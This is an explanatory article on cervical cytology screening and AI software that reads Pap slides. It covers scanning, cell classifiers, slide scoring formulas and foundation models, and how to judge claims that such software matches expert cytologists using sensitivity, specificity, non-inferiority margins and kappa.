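# AI screening of cytology slides: how it compares with expert cytologists, and what clinical validation requires

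## How cytology slides are read and what follows from the result

Cytology is the examination of loose cells under a microscope, usually to look for cancer or the changes that precede it. Its largest use is cervical screening (the Pap or smear test), in which a clinician takes cells from a healthy woman's cervix every few years and a laboratory checks them. Software now does part of this checking by picking out suspicious cells on a digital scan of the slide for a person to judge. Some systems also propose a grade for the whole slide. Researchers and manufacturers often report that such software reads slides as well as an expert. The value of that claim depends on what the expert does with a slide and what happens to the woman after the result.

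George Papanicolaou described malignant cells in vaginal fluid in 1928, and a 1941 publication with Herbert Traut brought the Pap smear into general use. In *Cervical Cancer Prevention in the Digital Era*, Balachandra, Emery and Liu write that cervical cancer incidence and deaths in high-income countries have fallen by more than 80% over seven decades. They credit the Pap smear together with better diagnosis and treatment of precancer. More than 85% of cases now occur in low- and middle-income countries.

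### From the clinic to the slide

The clinician brushes the area where the flat, layered cells of the outer cervix (squamous cells) meet the mucus-producing gland cells of the canal. Most squamous cancers start there. An evidence review by HRSA, a US federal health agency, attributes nearly 20% of US cervical cancers to adenocarcinoma, which starts in gland cells.

In the original method, the clinician smeared the cells straight onto glass, where they piled up and were often hidden by blood or mucus. Most laboratories in richer countries have since moved to liquid-based cytology. The clinician rinses the brush in a vial of preservative or drops it in, and a laboratory machine lays a thin, fairly even layer of cells on the slide. The two main commercial methods produce slides that look different, because ThinPrep draws the cells onto a filter and presses the filter against the glass, while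 SurePath spins the sample through a dense fluid to remove debris and then lets the cells settle. The laboratory can also test the leftover fluid for human papillomavirus (HPV), the sexually transmitted virus behind nearly all cervical cancers.

A technician then applies the Papanicolaou stain. One dye, haematoxylin, turns the nuclei dark blue. Others colour the surrounding cytoplasm orange, pink or blue-green, roughly according to how mature the cell is.

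### The search

A cytologist (a cytotechnologist in some countries) scans the slide at low magnification in overlapping strips and switches to high magnification when something looks wrong. Most of the evidence is in the nucleus. An abnormal nucleus is usually too large compared with those of normal cells on the same slide. The rule of thumb for a low-grade lesion is a nucleus with more than three times the area of a normal intermediate squamous cell's nucleus. In high-grade lesions the whole cell is often small, so the more useful sign is how much of the cell the nucleus fills. In abnormal nuclei, the chromatin (the DNA and protein inside the nucleus) looks dark and coarse instead of pale and fine, and the nuclear outline has notches or folds instead of being smooth. Cytologists also look at how cells are arranged, since abnormal gland cells crowd and overlap instead of forming the orderly,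 honeycomb-like sheets seen in healthy tissue.

None of these signs is conclusive by itself. Inflammation and tissue repair also enlarge nuclei, and after menopause the cells are immature and can be mistaken for high-grade disease. Missing high-grade disease is a worse error. High-grade cells are easy to overlook because they may be small and lie singly among harmless cells of similar size.

The Bethesda System, the standard scheme for reporting cervical cytology, requires at least about 5,000 well-preserved squamous cells on a liquid-based slide, and many slides hold tens of thousands. A slide from a woman with precancer may have only a few dozen abnormal cells, and most slides have none. *Diagnostic Yield and Performance of a Large Population-Based Cervical Cancer Screening Program* covered 40,000 women in rural Shanxi, a Chinese province with high rates of the disease. Readers called 6.76%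 of the women's slides abnormal, and biopsies confirmed serious precancer or cancer in 218 women, or 0.55%. Even in a high-risk region, a cytologist could read close to 200 slides for each confirmed case.

The cytologist marks suspicious cells and passes the slide to a pathologist, the physician who makes the final diagnosis and signs the report. In many laboratories the cytologist can report negative slides alone, except for a share that colleagues re-read for quality control. The pathologist can therefore correct false alarms but rarely sees the slides on which the cytologist missed abnormal cells.

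### The report and the biopsy

The Bethesda System dates from 1988, and its third edition from 2014. England uses different terms (low-grade and high-grade "dyskaryosis" for abnormal nuclei), but its categories roughly match Bethesda's. The next steps below are typical, but they differ between countries and can change with a woman's HPV result and history.

| Bethesda result | What the reader saw | Usual next step |
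|---|---|---|
| NILM (negative for intraepithelial lesion or malignancy) | No sign of precancer or cancer | Routine recall, or an earlier repeat if she has HPV |
| Unsatisfactory | Too few cells, or cells hidden by blood or inflammation | New sample |
| ASC-US (atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance) | Slight changes of doubtful meaning | HPV test; colposcopy if positive |
| LSIL (low-grade squamous intraepithelial lesion) | Changes typical of an active HPV infection | Colposcopy, or repeat testing if she has no HPV |
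| ASC-H (atypical squamous cells, cannot exclude HSIL) | Doubtful changes that could be high-grade | Colposcopy |
| HSIL (high-grade squamous intraepithelial lesion) | Changes typical of precancer | Colposcopy and biopsy, sometimes immediate treatment |
| AGC (atypical glandular cells) | Abnormal gland cells from the cervix or womb | Colposcopy with sampling of the canal |
| Cancer | Cells that look malignant | Urgent colposcopy and biopsy |

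Colposcopy is an examination of the cervix under magnification, in which the examiner usually takes a biopsy from any suspicious area. A pathologist grades the tissue on a separate scale, cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN). USPSTF's *Cervical Cancer* (2024), a draft recommendation from the US Preventive Services Task Force, counts CIN2 and CIN3 as precancer. CIN2+ means CIN2 or anything worse, including cancer, and CIN3+ means CIN3 or cancer. The two scales are easy to confuse. HSIL describes loose cells on a slide and is in effect a prediction of CIN3, which describes tissue.

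Some cytology categories predict disease better than others, and HPV status gives a rough idea of how much. *Effectiveness of high-risk human papillomavirus genotyping for cervical cancer screening* followed 9,218 women in rural China and found a high-risk type of the virus in 89.6% of those with HSIL, compared with 29.8% of those with ASC-US. ASC-US was also by far the most common abnormal result, at 8.4% of all women, so much of a laboratory's abnormal output falls in the least predictive category.

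Doctors treat high-grade lesions by cutting out or destroying the affected tissue. This is far milder than cancer treatment, but many lesions would clear on their own, and USPSTF lists cervical weakness and preterm labour in later pregnancies among the possible harms of treating them. A false positive can therefore expose a woman to physical harm as well as worry and a wasted appointment.

### Counting right and wrong answers

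Evaluators compare each test result with a reference standard, the method they take as the truth. For cervical screening this is usually a biopsy showing CIN2+. *A cross‐sectional study on HPV testing with type 16/18 genotyping* reported such figures for HPV testing in 11,064 women from one Chinese county. Its percentages, scaled to 10,000 women, imply roughly these counts:

| | CIN2+ | No CIN2+ | Total |
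|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 123 | 858 | 981 |
| Test negative | 14 | 9,005 | 9,019 |
| Total | 137 | 9,863 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased women who test positive (123 of 137, or 90%). Specificity is the share of disease-free women who test negative (9,005 of 9,863, or 91.3%). Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct (123 of 981, or 12.5%). About seven in eight positive results are wrong, even with specificity above 90%, because disease-free women outnumber diseased women 72 to one.

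Positive predictive value rises as a disease becomes more common, even if the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 women had CIN2+, as might happen in a set of slides to which researchers had added extra abnormal cases. The test would flag 1,800 of them and 696 women without it, so 72% of the women flagged would have CIN2+.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the lowest category that counts as positive. A laboratory that sets this threshold at ASC-US detects more disease than one that sets it at LSIL, but it also refers more healthy women. A sensitivity figure for cytology therefore means little without the threshold used and the grade of CIN that counted as disease.

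### Why many countries test for HPV first

In the same Chinese county, cytology had a sensitivity of 66.7%, so based on the numbers in the table it would have missed about 46 of the 137 women, while the HPV test missed 14. An HPV test detects the virus's genetic material by machine, so nobody has to find a rare cell. It can also detect infection before a lesion exists. The drawback is that infection is common and most infections go away without doing harm. China also had a practical motive, because a shortage of cytologists limits how many women a cytology programme can reach.

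The trial evidence favours HPV testing fairly clearly. USPSTF pooled eight studies with 637,241 women and found that HPV-first screening detected 1.8 times as many CIN3+ lesions as cytology in a single round. In the next round of two randomised trials with 67,298 women, the HPV groups had only 0.42 and 0.22 times as many CIN3+ lesions as the cytology groups. The first-round result alone could mean that HPV testing finds lesions that would never have mattered, but the lower counts in the next round are what one would expect if the first HPV test had caught disease that cytology missed until later.

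A large recent comparison tested whole strategies, each with a second test to sort the positives. *Age-specific clinical performance of HPV-based vs. cytology-based cervical cancer screening* (2025) covered 28,501 women in China:

| | HPV test, cytology triage | Cytology, HPV triage |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for CIN2+, at baseline | 96.9% | 79.7% |
| Specificity, at baseline | 88.8% | 92.7% |
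| Sensitivity for CIN2+, over three years | 93.1% | 58.1% |
| Specificity, over three years | 89.6% | 92.4% |

If 137 in every 10,000 women had CIN2+, as in the earlier table, the HPV-first strategy would find about 24 more of them at baseline and produce about 385 more false positives. Over three years, women with a negative HPV test had a 0.2% risk of CIN2+, while cytology's sensitivity fell by more than 20 points. The low risk after a negative HPV test is the main argument for longer gaps between tests. Cytology's sensitivity was lowest in women aged 35 or younger, at 66.7% against 100% for HPV testing, though such round figures suggest that the group had few cases.

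HPV testing still needs a second step, because it flags too many women to send them all for colposcopy. In China's national programme, *Real-world effectiveness of primary screening with high-risk human papillomavirus testing* found that 10.1% of women screened by HPV testing were positive, against 4.0% of those screened by cytology. After HPV-positive women had a further test (cytology, or a check for the most dangerous HPV types), 3.5% of all HPV-screened women needed colposcopy, against 4.0% of those screened by cytology. That difference was mostly due to the programme's low threshold for referral after cytology, which was ASC-US or worse.

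HPV-first screening still uses cytology, but in a different role. The laboratory receives perhaps a tenth as many slides, and disease is much more common among them. In the two-by-two table, CIN2+ affects one woman in 73 overall and one in eight of those with a positive HPV test. Reading slides from HPV-positive women is therefore a different task from reading slides from all screened women, both for a cytologist and for a program.

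### Current policy in the United States and England

US laboratories get slides of both kinds. HRSA's *Update to the Women's Preventive Services Guidelines* (2026) recommends cytology every three years for women aged 21 to 29. For women aged 30 to 65, it prefers an HPV test every five years and accepts HPV testing and cytology together at the same interval. Where HPV testing is not available, it recommends cytology alone every three years. HRSA declined requests in seven public comments to rank the three options equally, citing newer evidence that HPV testing finds more precancer and leaves less to be found at the next round of screening. Women aged 30 and over may also collect their own sample for the HPV test. From 2027, most private insurance plans must cover all this without charge, including any follow-up cytology or biopsy.

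The Task Force's draft is slightly more favorable to cytology, keeping cytology alone every three years as an acceptable alternative for women over 30. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (AcademyHealth, 2026) reports that the draft dates from December 2024 and that the panel took it up again on 19 November 2026.

Cervical screening in England starts with an HPV test at every age. Healthcare Management reports that women aged 24 to 64 are invited every five years, or more often after a positive HPV test. A laboratory reads cytology only when the HPV test is positive. Women with abnormal cells then go for colposcopy, while those with normal cells have another HPV test a year later.

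About 70% of eligible women in England are up to date with cervical screening, according to *What does HPV self-testing mean for cervical screening in England?* (Brooks, 2026). To reach the others, the NHS has begun to offer home HPV kits to people aged 30 to 65 who have not responded to earlier invitations. *NHS rolls out discreet home testing kits against cervical cancer* (NHS England, 2026) cites a trial which suggested that the kits could raise the number screened by about 400,000 people a year. A vaginal swab taken at home can be tested for HPV but does not give a usable cervical slide, so a woman who tests positive still has to see a clinician for the cytology sample.

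### Other samples, and earlier machines

Cytology is also used for other organs. Laboratories look for bladder cancer in urine, and for thyroid cancer in cells drawn from a lump with a fine needle. Lung samples are collected as sputum, by brushing the airways or with a needle. Fluid from around the lungs or in the abdomen can contain cells from a cancer that has spread. Each type of sample has its own normal cells and reporting categories. Patients who have these tests usually already have a symptom or a lump.

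Machines have helped read cervical slides since the 1990s, when PAPNET was followed by FocalPoint and the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scan a slide and direct the cytologist to the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. Balachandra and colleagues conclude that these systems were at least as sensitive as manual screening and no less specific, but MAVARIC, a large English randomised trial, found machine-assisted reading less sensitive than manual reading.

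## How the software finds abnormal cells and grades a slide

Systems newer than FocalPoint and the ThinPrep Imaging System scan the whole slide to produce a digital image (a whole-slide image) and analyse it with neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The software divides the image into smaller pieces, finds the cells, scores them, combines the scores and applies a cut-off. If it misses an abnormal cell at one step, it rarely recovers that cell later.

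### Scanning a slide that has depth

A cytologist refocuses constantly while reading a slide, because cells are not flat. Onishi, Miyamoto and colleagues (2026) report in *Dataset of multi-focus (Z-stack) images* that cells and nuclei are several micrometres to more than 10 micrometres thick, even on liquid-based slides. A high-power lens keeps only about a micrometre in focus at once. Anything above or below that blurs, which hides the coarse chromatin and notched outline that mark an abnormal nucleus. The problem is worst in crowded groups, because their cells lie at different heights and cannot all be in focus at once.

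*Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* (Sultana, Condorovici and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways scanners deal with this. Scanning one plane is quick but loses whatever lies outside it. A z-stack (a set of images at different depths) keeps the detail, but the files are typically 5 to 15 times as large. Some scanners merge the stack into one image, taking the sharpest part of each layer. This saves space but can leave artefacts that a network may learn as if they were features of cells.

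Merging also fails where the stack is too shallow. In *Deep-Learning Approaches for Cervical Cytology Nuclei Segmentation in Whole Slide Images*, researchers merged three planes a micrometre apart and excluded dense areas that the outer planes did not bring fully into focus. Abnormal gland cells often lie in such dense groups. Hologic's Genius system records 14 planes, which cover a depth of more than 24 micrometres, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's review summary, *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*.

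Sultana and colleagues reviewed 28 cervical datasets and found no scanning mode reported for 57% of them. Readers of a published accuracy figure often cannot tell which of these errors the images contained.

### Whole-slide edge tomography

*Clinical-grade autonomous cytopathology through whole-slide edge tomography* (Nitta, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that records up to 40 layers. Some of the tumour clusters it imaged were about 20 micrometres thick, far too thick for a three-plane scan to cover.

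A light-emitting diode shines through the slide, one motorised stage moves the slide sideways, and another changes the focus. At each position, the camera takes a picture of about 20 million pixels at every depth, capturing up to 50 pictures a second. With 40 layers, a SurePath slide produces about 140 billion voxels (pixels with a depth) from 173 positions, and a ThinPrep slide produces about 391 billion from 485. The system can resolve details 0.22 micrometres across and one micrometre deep.

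The volume of data is the harder problem. "Edge" refers to a small computer inside the scanner that compresses the images before storing them. It encodes the stack of layers as a video, using the common HEVC standard. Neighbouring layers resemble each other much as successive video frames do, so the file can record mainly the differences. A ten-layer SurePath scan holds about 35 billion voxels and takes up about 1 GB at the best quality setting, or 170 MB at the lowest. File size grows in proportion to the number of layers, so 40 layers would need about 4 GB at the best setting. A server later stitches the images from different positions into one that a cytologist can navigate and refocus on screen.

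Compression discards some detail, but Nitta and colleagues inspected images by eye and judged the loss negligible above a certain level of fidelity, which their high and medium settings met. Scanning a slide takes about three minutes with 10 layers and eight minutes with 40, so a machine capturing all 40 layers can scan only seven or eight slides an hour, not counting loading time.

### Cutting up the image and finding the cells

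A whole-slide image is too large for a network to process in one piece. Some systems cut it into a grid of square tiles, each with several cells or none. This works without first locating the cells, but tile edges can cut through a cell or a cluster. Other systems first detect each nucleus and then cut out a small picture centred on it. This gives cleaner pictures, but the system never scores a nucleus that the detector misses.

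Nitta and colleagues chose the second approach and set their detector to accept any object with at least a 0.5% probability of being a nucleus. The resulting counts agreed closely with manual counts overall, though the detector sometimes marked cell edges and background as nuclei. The team accepted these errors because the next network could reject such objects. They also point out that abnormal cells vary more in shape than normal ones, which makes a detector more likely to miss them.

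The same nucleus usually appears in several layers, so the software groups those detections, picks the sharpest layer and crops a 224 by 224 pixel image from it. The classifier therefore still works on a flat image. The extra layers ensure that this image is in focus, but they do not give the classifier the cell's three-dimensional shape or fully separate overlapping cells.

### Scoring each cell

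The Landing CytoScanner, a Chinese system, gives each cell a single score for how abnormal it looks. Bao, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, trained it on 103,793 cell images that two cytologists had sorted into normal and abnormal. The researchers left out every cell on which the two cytologists disagreed. This made the labels cleaner but left the network few borderline cells to learn from, and such cells are common in practice.

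The classifier in the tomography system gives each cell a probability for each of ten types. Three of the types are abnormal (LSIL, HSIL and adenocarcinoma), and the rest include white blood cells, several kinds of normal cell, and debris. On single cells, its specificity was above 98% for every type, and its area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.99 for most. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

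Those figures are less reassuring than they look because abnormal cells are rare. *Needle in a Haystack* (Chatterjee, Basic and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a positive Pap smear often has only 10 to 20 malignant cells among 100,000 or more. A classifier with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 1,000 of 100,000 normal cells. To grade the slide, the software must distinguish the few malignant cells from these false positives.

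False positives also tend to involve particular kinds of cells. At a community screening centre, Nitta and colleagues found that the software often mistook navicular cells for LSIL. Navicular cells are harmless squamous cells full of glycogen, a stored sugar, and are most common in young women. The team added them as an eleventh cell type, using a few hundred labelled examples, and false positives fell.

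Gland cells remained difficult to classify because they cluster and look different depending on the angle at which they lie. Normal gland cells were one of two cell types with an AUC below 0.99. Individual adenocarcinoma cells scored well, but the slide-level tests used only the LSIL and HSIL counts. The good single-cell results therefore do not show that the system would catch a slide with glandular disease.

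### A weighted sum of cell scores

The CytoScanner turns thousands of cell scores into one slide score with a fixed formula:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-m}S_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-m}}$$

Here $S_m$ is the score of cell number $m$, and $M$ is the number of cells. Bao and colleagues do not spell out the order of the cells, but the formula only makes sense if the highest score comes first. Each cell then counts for about 37% as much as the one before it. Take a slide with just three cells, with invented scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1:

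| Rank | Score | Weight | Share of total weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.368 | 66.5% | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.135 | 24.5% | 0.073 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 9.0% | 0.009 |

The slide scores 0.68, while a plain average would give 0.43. A score below 0.5 broadly corresponds to a normal slide, so this slide counts as abnormal only because of its highest-scoring cell. If that cell had scored 0.3, the slide would have scored 0.28.

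On a real slide with thousands of cells, the highest-scoring cell carries 63% of the weight and the top three carry 95%. This suits a disease that may show in only a few cells, but it also means one wrong score can change the result. If a speck of debris scores 0.9 and every real cell scores 0.1, the slide scores 0.61 and counts as abnormal. The formula also ignores how many cells look suspicious. If the highest-scoring cells on a slide are 200 mildly suspicious ones at 0.45, the slide scores 0.45 and passes as normal, although a cytologist might well worry about so many.

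Nitta and colleagues' software scores a slide by counting the cells whose LSIL or HSIL probability reaches 0.80, so a single speck of debris has little effect on the score. However, false positives accumulate on slides with many cells, and the slides in their data had from several thousand to several hundred thousand. If one normal cell in 1,000 reached the threshold by mistake, a slide with 5,000 normal cells would have 5 false positives and one with 300,000 would have 300.

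This affects how to interpret some of the team's results. The software found many LSIL cells on certain slides that cytologists had called negative, and these slides often held a great many cells. The team suggests that the cytologists overlooked abnormal cells among so many others, but accumulated false positives would produce much the same result. LSIL cell counts were higher in negative slides from women with HPV than in those from women without it, which supports the team's explanation, but the difference was small.

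### Multiple-instance learning with attention

Both methods above need cytologists to label individual cells for training, which takes a lot of their time. Multiple-instance learning needs only the result for each slide, which laboratories already have. It treats the slide as a bag of tiles. A positive label means at least one tile is abnormal but doesn't identify which.

Early versions scored every tile and took either the highest score or the average. The highest score has the same weakness as the CytoScanner's formula, and averaging drowns the signal: one abnormal tile among 3,000 gets 0.03% of the weight. Attention lets the network learn the weights. An image network first turns each tile into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which summarises its appearance. A second, smaller network gives each tile a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The slide's embedding is the weighted sum

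$$z=\sum_i a_i h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the embedding of tile $i$ and $a_i$ its weight. A final layer turns $z$ into a result. During training, the weights shift towards tiles that help predict the slide labels.

Tiles with high attention weights need not contain abnormal cells. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that when fewer than 1% of tiles are abnormal, attention can settle on spurious patterns. For example, if one laboratory supplied most of the positive slides, its shade of stain might predict the label quite well. Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *ASMIL*, tested four attention methods on two public slide datasets and found that the weights kept oscillating from one round of training to the next. They also describe a known tendency for weights to concentrate on too few tiles. A heat map of attention weights is therefore weak evidence that a program has found the right cells.

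Another problem is that each embedding summarises a whole tile, so one abnormal cell among dozens of normal ones changes the embedding only slightly. In *One Tile, Multiple Instances*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) split each tile's features into four groups and used attention to weight each group separately. Performance improved in 67 of 72 comparisons, though on cervical slides the AUC rose by less than 0.02 every time. Cutting smaller tiles was a poor substitute because it produced up to 43 times as many tiles, and results did not improve steadily as the tiles shrank.

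Chatterjee and colleagues train without any examples of abnormal cells. Their preferred network learns to place the embeddings of normal cells close to one central point, and scores a new cell by its distance from that point. When 1% or less of the cells in a bone marrow test were abnormal, it ranked abnormal cells better than methods that learned from slide labels. At the lowest percentage, however, each test included only two abnormal cells. The team did not test the method on cervical slides.

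### UniCAS, a foundation model

All these methods depend on how well the image network represents a cell. A foundation model is a large network that learns such representations from unlabelled images. Developers then attach a small "head" for each task. In *UniCAS*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a foundation model on 48,532 cervical slides, cut into about 80 million tiles.

Their training method, DINOv2, uses two copies of a network, the student and the teacher. The teacher is a slow-moving average of past versions of the student. From each tile, the program takes two large crops and eight small ones and varies their colour and brightness. The student processes the small crops, and training adjusts it until its output matches the teacher's output for the large crops. Training also adjusts the student to fill in hidden parts of the large crops. Over a million training steps, the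 network learns to produce similar embeddings for related images, without anyone labelling a cell.

The head combines the tiles using a form of attention. In one pass, it checks the slide for abnormal cells, candidiasis (a yeast infection), and clue cells (a sign of bacterial vaginosis). For each of these, it keeps the 256 most relevant of the slide's 1,600 to 4,800 tiles at each round of processing and masks the rest, so an abnormal tile that ranks too low is unlikely to affect the result.

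The AUC was 0.926 for abnormal cells, 0.926 for candidiasis and 0.984 for clue cells, and this step took about 10 seconds per slide. Jiang and colleagues call detecting abnormal cells "cancer screening", but 71% of the abnormal slides in the training collection were ASC-US, the least predictive category. About 99% of the slides used to develop and test that task were also in the unlabelled training set. The AUC of 0.901 on an outside set of 2,012 slides is probably a better guide to performance.

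Grading was much weaker. In a test on 970 slides, the AUC was 0.61 for ASC-US, 0.66 for ASC-H, 0.74 for LSIL and 0.81 for HSIL. It was above 0.98 for all three categories in a public dataset, but that dataset contains only 600 selected images and no ASC-US or ASC-H. The training collection had few slides from the categories that mattered most, with 175 HSIL and 419 AGC, and the grading test left out AGC. The study used no biopsies, so all these figures measure agreement with cytologists' labels.

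Two outside groups have since tested UniCAS. Liu and colleagues ran it on 978 cervical slides with two attention methods and got AUCs of 0.937 and 0.954, about 0.02 higher than with a general-purpose image model. In *Refining Cytology Predictions with Conditional Random Fields*, Dausort, Godelaine and colleagues (2026) used eight image networks to judge which cell pictures resembled each other, and UniCAS did worse than two of them, DinoBloom and GigaPath. Jiang and colleagues had reported that UniCAS beat GigaPath, which was trained on tissue slides. Four of the ten datasets in Dausort and Godelaine's comparison covered blood, bone marrow, breast or body fluids, so the result may not hold for cervical cells, but it is a reason to doubt that training on cervical slides guarantees the best description of a cell.

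UniCAS can also help to outline overlapping cells, mark suspicious ones and sharpen blurred scans. To sharpen scans, Jiang and colleagues scanned 550 slides at nine depths and trained a program to turn an out-of-focus layer into an image close to the sharp one made by merging the layers. This could help laboratories that scan at only one depth. But the program fills in detail that the scanner never recorded, and a reader would struggle to tell an invented chromatin pattern from a real one.

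### Choosing a cut-off

AUC summarises performance over every possible cut-off, but a working system has to use one, and choosing it involves the same trade-off as choosing a Bethesda threshold. The tomography system needs two cut-offs, one for the probability at which a cell counts as abnormal and one for the number of such cells that makes a slide positive. Nitta and colleagues found that the AUC barely changed as they moved the first between 0.60 and 0.90. The second must still be chosen, and a change of stain or scanner can shift the scores enough to make a previously chosen value wrong.

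Slides with too few cells need a separate rule because a nearly empty slide will otherwise tend to score as normal. The CytoScanner rejected 3.3% of slides as unsatisfactory, and about 95% of those had fewer than 5,000 cells. Genius shows the reader a cell count, which in FDA's summary was about 10% higher than a cytologist's estimate near 5,000 cells. Based on the fitted line, Genius would show 5,000 cells for a slide with about 4,500.

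### A gallery or a grade

With Genius, the cytologist grades the slide. The software selects cells and cell groups and displays them in a gallery beside the whole image, in five rows of six, with six more available in each row. The rows correspond to diagnostic categories. The first four prioritize abnormal cells, then cells that show whether the sample is adequate, and the last is for infections. The cytologist must review the whole gallery before choosing a Bethesda category, can move around the full image, and should return to the glass slide if in doubt.

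The gallery therefore shows at most 60 objects from a slide of as many as 100,000 cells. The CytoScanner shows only 20, while Chatterjee and colleagues suggest 400. A larger gallery is more likely to include a rare abnormal cell but takes longer to read. If the software leaves out every abnormal cell, the gallery looks like a healthy woman's, and the cytologist has no particular reason to search the rest of the image.

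Hologic tested the gallery on 30 abnormal slides, scanning each nine times and showing the results to three cytologists. The cytologists found at least one abnormal object in all 810 readings, including those of the five AGC slides. But the slides seem to have been fairly easy. On the HSIL slides, readers marked at least 12 abnormal objects every time, so the test provides little evidence of how the gallery performs on slides with only a few abnormal cells.

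The CytoScanner also gives each slide a score and sorts slides into normal, abnormal and unsatisfactory. In Bao and colleagues' programme, technicians assigned a Bethesda category to the abnormal slides and gave the normal ones a rapid review. The tomography system is meant to triage slides without a reader, and its slide-level AUCs were 0.86 to 0.97 at four centres. When a program classifies slides itself, an evaluator can check directly whether each result is right. A program that only shows a gallery gives no result to check, so the evaluator has to compare cytologists using the gallery with cytologists working unaided.

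## Defining a match: the task, the expert and the reference standard

Two programs can both "match cytologists" and still differ widely in how much disease they find, because cytologists differ widely. In ATHENA, a US trial of HPV testing, four large laboratories read slides from 46,887 women whose risk factors and rates of CIN were similar across laboratories. *Interlaboratory variation in the performance of liquid-based cytology* (2012) reports that cytology's sensitivity for CIN2+ ranged from 42% at one laboratory to 73% at another, while the HPV test's sensitivity varied only from 88.2% to 90.1%. A program with a sensitivity of 60% would find much more disease than cytology at the first laboratory but much less than cytology at the second.

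The type of slide also matters. In *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology*, ordinary Pap cytology had a sensitivity for CIN2+ of 84.7% on ThinPrep slides and 58.5% on SurePath slides. The researchers did not design the study to compare the two, so other differences may explain part of the gap, but a program tested against the SurePath readers would have had a much lower sensitivity to match.

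A fair test gives cytologists the information they would have at work, even if the program sees only the image, because that information can affect how they read a slide. England's pilot of HPV-first screening let researchers compare readers who knew that a woman had HPV with readers who did not. Rebolj (2022), in *Cytology interpretation after a change to HPV testing in primary cervical screening*, found that this knowledge was associated with 16% higher odds of sending a woman with any abnormality straight to colposcopy, and 17% higher odds of finding CIN2+ that way.

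The comparison also depends on the threshold for a positive result. Bao and colleagues, whose CytoScanner study in Hubei province is the largest comparison of this kind, report a sensitivity for CIN2+ of 90.1% with the software and 84.3% without it, counting LSIL or worse as positive. If ASC-US also counts as positive, their counts give 99.9% and 97.9%, so the gap shrinks from about six points to two with the same slides and readers. Evaluators also need to set the program's own cut-off before anyone sees the results. Choosing it afterwards, on the same slides, lets them tune the program to those slides, while the cytologists had no such chance to adjust.

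A complete claim might therefore be: "The program alone reads ThinPrep slides from HPV-positive women, using a cut-off fixed in advance. Its sensitivity for biopsy-confirmed CIN3+ is at most five percentage points lower than that of cytologists who routinely read such slides, and its specificity is at most two points lower." Few published claims are nearly this complete.

### Agreement, accuracy and the margin

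People use "match" for at least four different findings. The weakest is agreement, which means that the program and the cytologist usually give the same result. Researchers can measure agreement without knowing which women have the disease. Equal accuracy means that the program and the cytologist are right equally often, so measuring it requires a reference standard. Non-inferiority means that the program is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, and superiority means that it is better.

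Equal accuracy is the easiest of these to get wrong, because researchers often infer it from the absence of a statistically significant difference. A small study will rarely find one, even when accuracy does differ. The invented results below show how the conclusions differ with a margin of five percentage points of sensitivity.

| Program minus cytologists | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
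|---|---|---|
| −1 point | −9 to +7 | Unsettled: no significant difference, but a loss of nine points is possible |
| −2 points | −3.5 to −0.5 | Non-inferior, although less sensitive |
| −8 points | −10 to −6 | Inferior |
| +4 points | +1 to +7 | Superior |

As the second row shows, a program can be measurably worse than cytologists and still pass, so choosing the margin is a medical judgement as much as a statistical one. Studies with narrow margins also need to enroll far more women.

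Sensitivity and specificity each need a margin, because a program can reach almost any sensitivity if its makers lower the cut-off far enough. Bao and colleagues describe the software's specificity as "clinically equivalent" to manual reading. It was 0.4 percentage points lower (confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6), or about 40 extra false positives per 10,000 healthy women. Few people would object to so small a loss, but Bao and colleagues set no margin in their methods and judged the specificity equivalent after seeing the result.

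### How readers can agree on 95% of slides while one misses three times as much

Suppose two readers examine slides from the same 10,000 women, 137 of whom have CIN2+. The numbers are invented.

| | CIN2+ | No CIN2+ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both call it positive | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Only reader A does | 60 | 235 | 295 |
| Only reader B does | 5 | 200 | 205 |
| Neither does | 22 | 9,128 | 9,150 |
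| Total | 137 | 9,863 | 10,000 |

A and B agree on 9,500 of 10,000 slides (95%), and their specificities are almost the same, at 94.6% for A and 94.9% for B. But A finds 110 of the 137 women with CIN2+ (80%), while B finds 55 (40%). Agreement is high despite this difference because nearly all of it comes from healthy women with obviously normal slides.

Cohen's kappa tries to deal with the problem by discounting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

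$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each reader kept their own overall rate of positives but assigned them at random. A calls 6.45% of slides positive and B calls 5.55%, so $p_e$ is 0.887 and kappa is 0.56. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and 0.56 is usually called "moderate".

Kappa doesn't show which reader is right. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) discourages using either kappa or overall agreement alone. It recommends reporting the share of the comparison reader's positives that are also positive on the new test, and the corresponding share of negatives. In one of its examples, two tests each agree with a comparison method on 96.5% of 572 people, but the first matches 67.8% of the comparison method's positives and the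 second matches 97.6%.

These paired figures can mislead because they change with the mix of patients. In another FDA example, positive agreement drops from 90.9% to 76.8% when the study includes four times as many people without the disease, although neither test has changed. Agreement measured on slides rich in abnormal cases therefore does not apply to ordinary screening.

### How far experts disagree

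The classic measurement comes from ALTS, a US trial on how to manage mildly abnormal results. *Interobserver reproducibility of cervical cytologic and histologic interpretations* (Stoler and Schiffman, 2001) compared the original pathologist's reading of 4,948 liquid-based slides with that of a quality-control pathologist who did not know the first result. Kappa was 0.46, lower than for the two invented readers above. The original pathologists also tended to give the more severe result.

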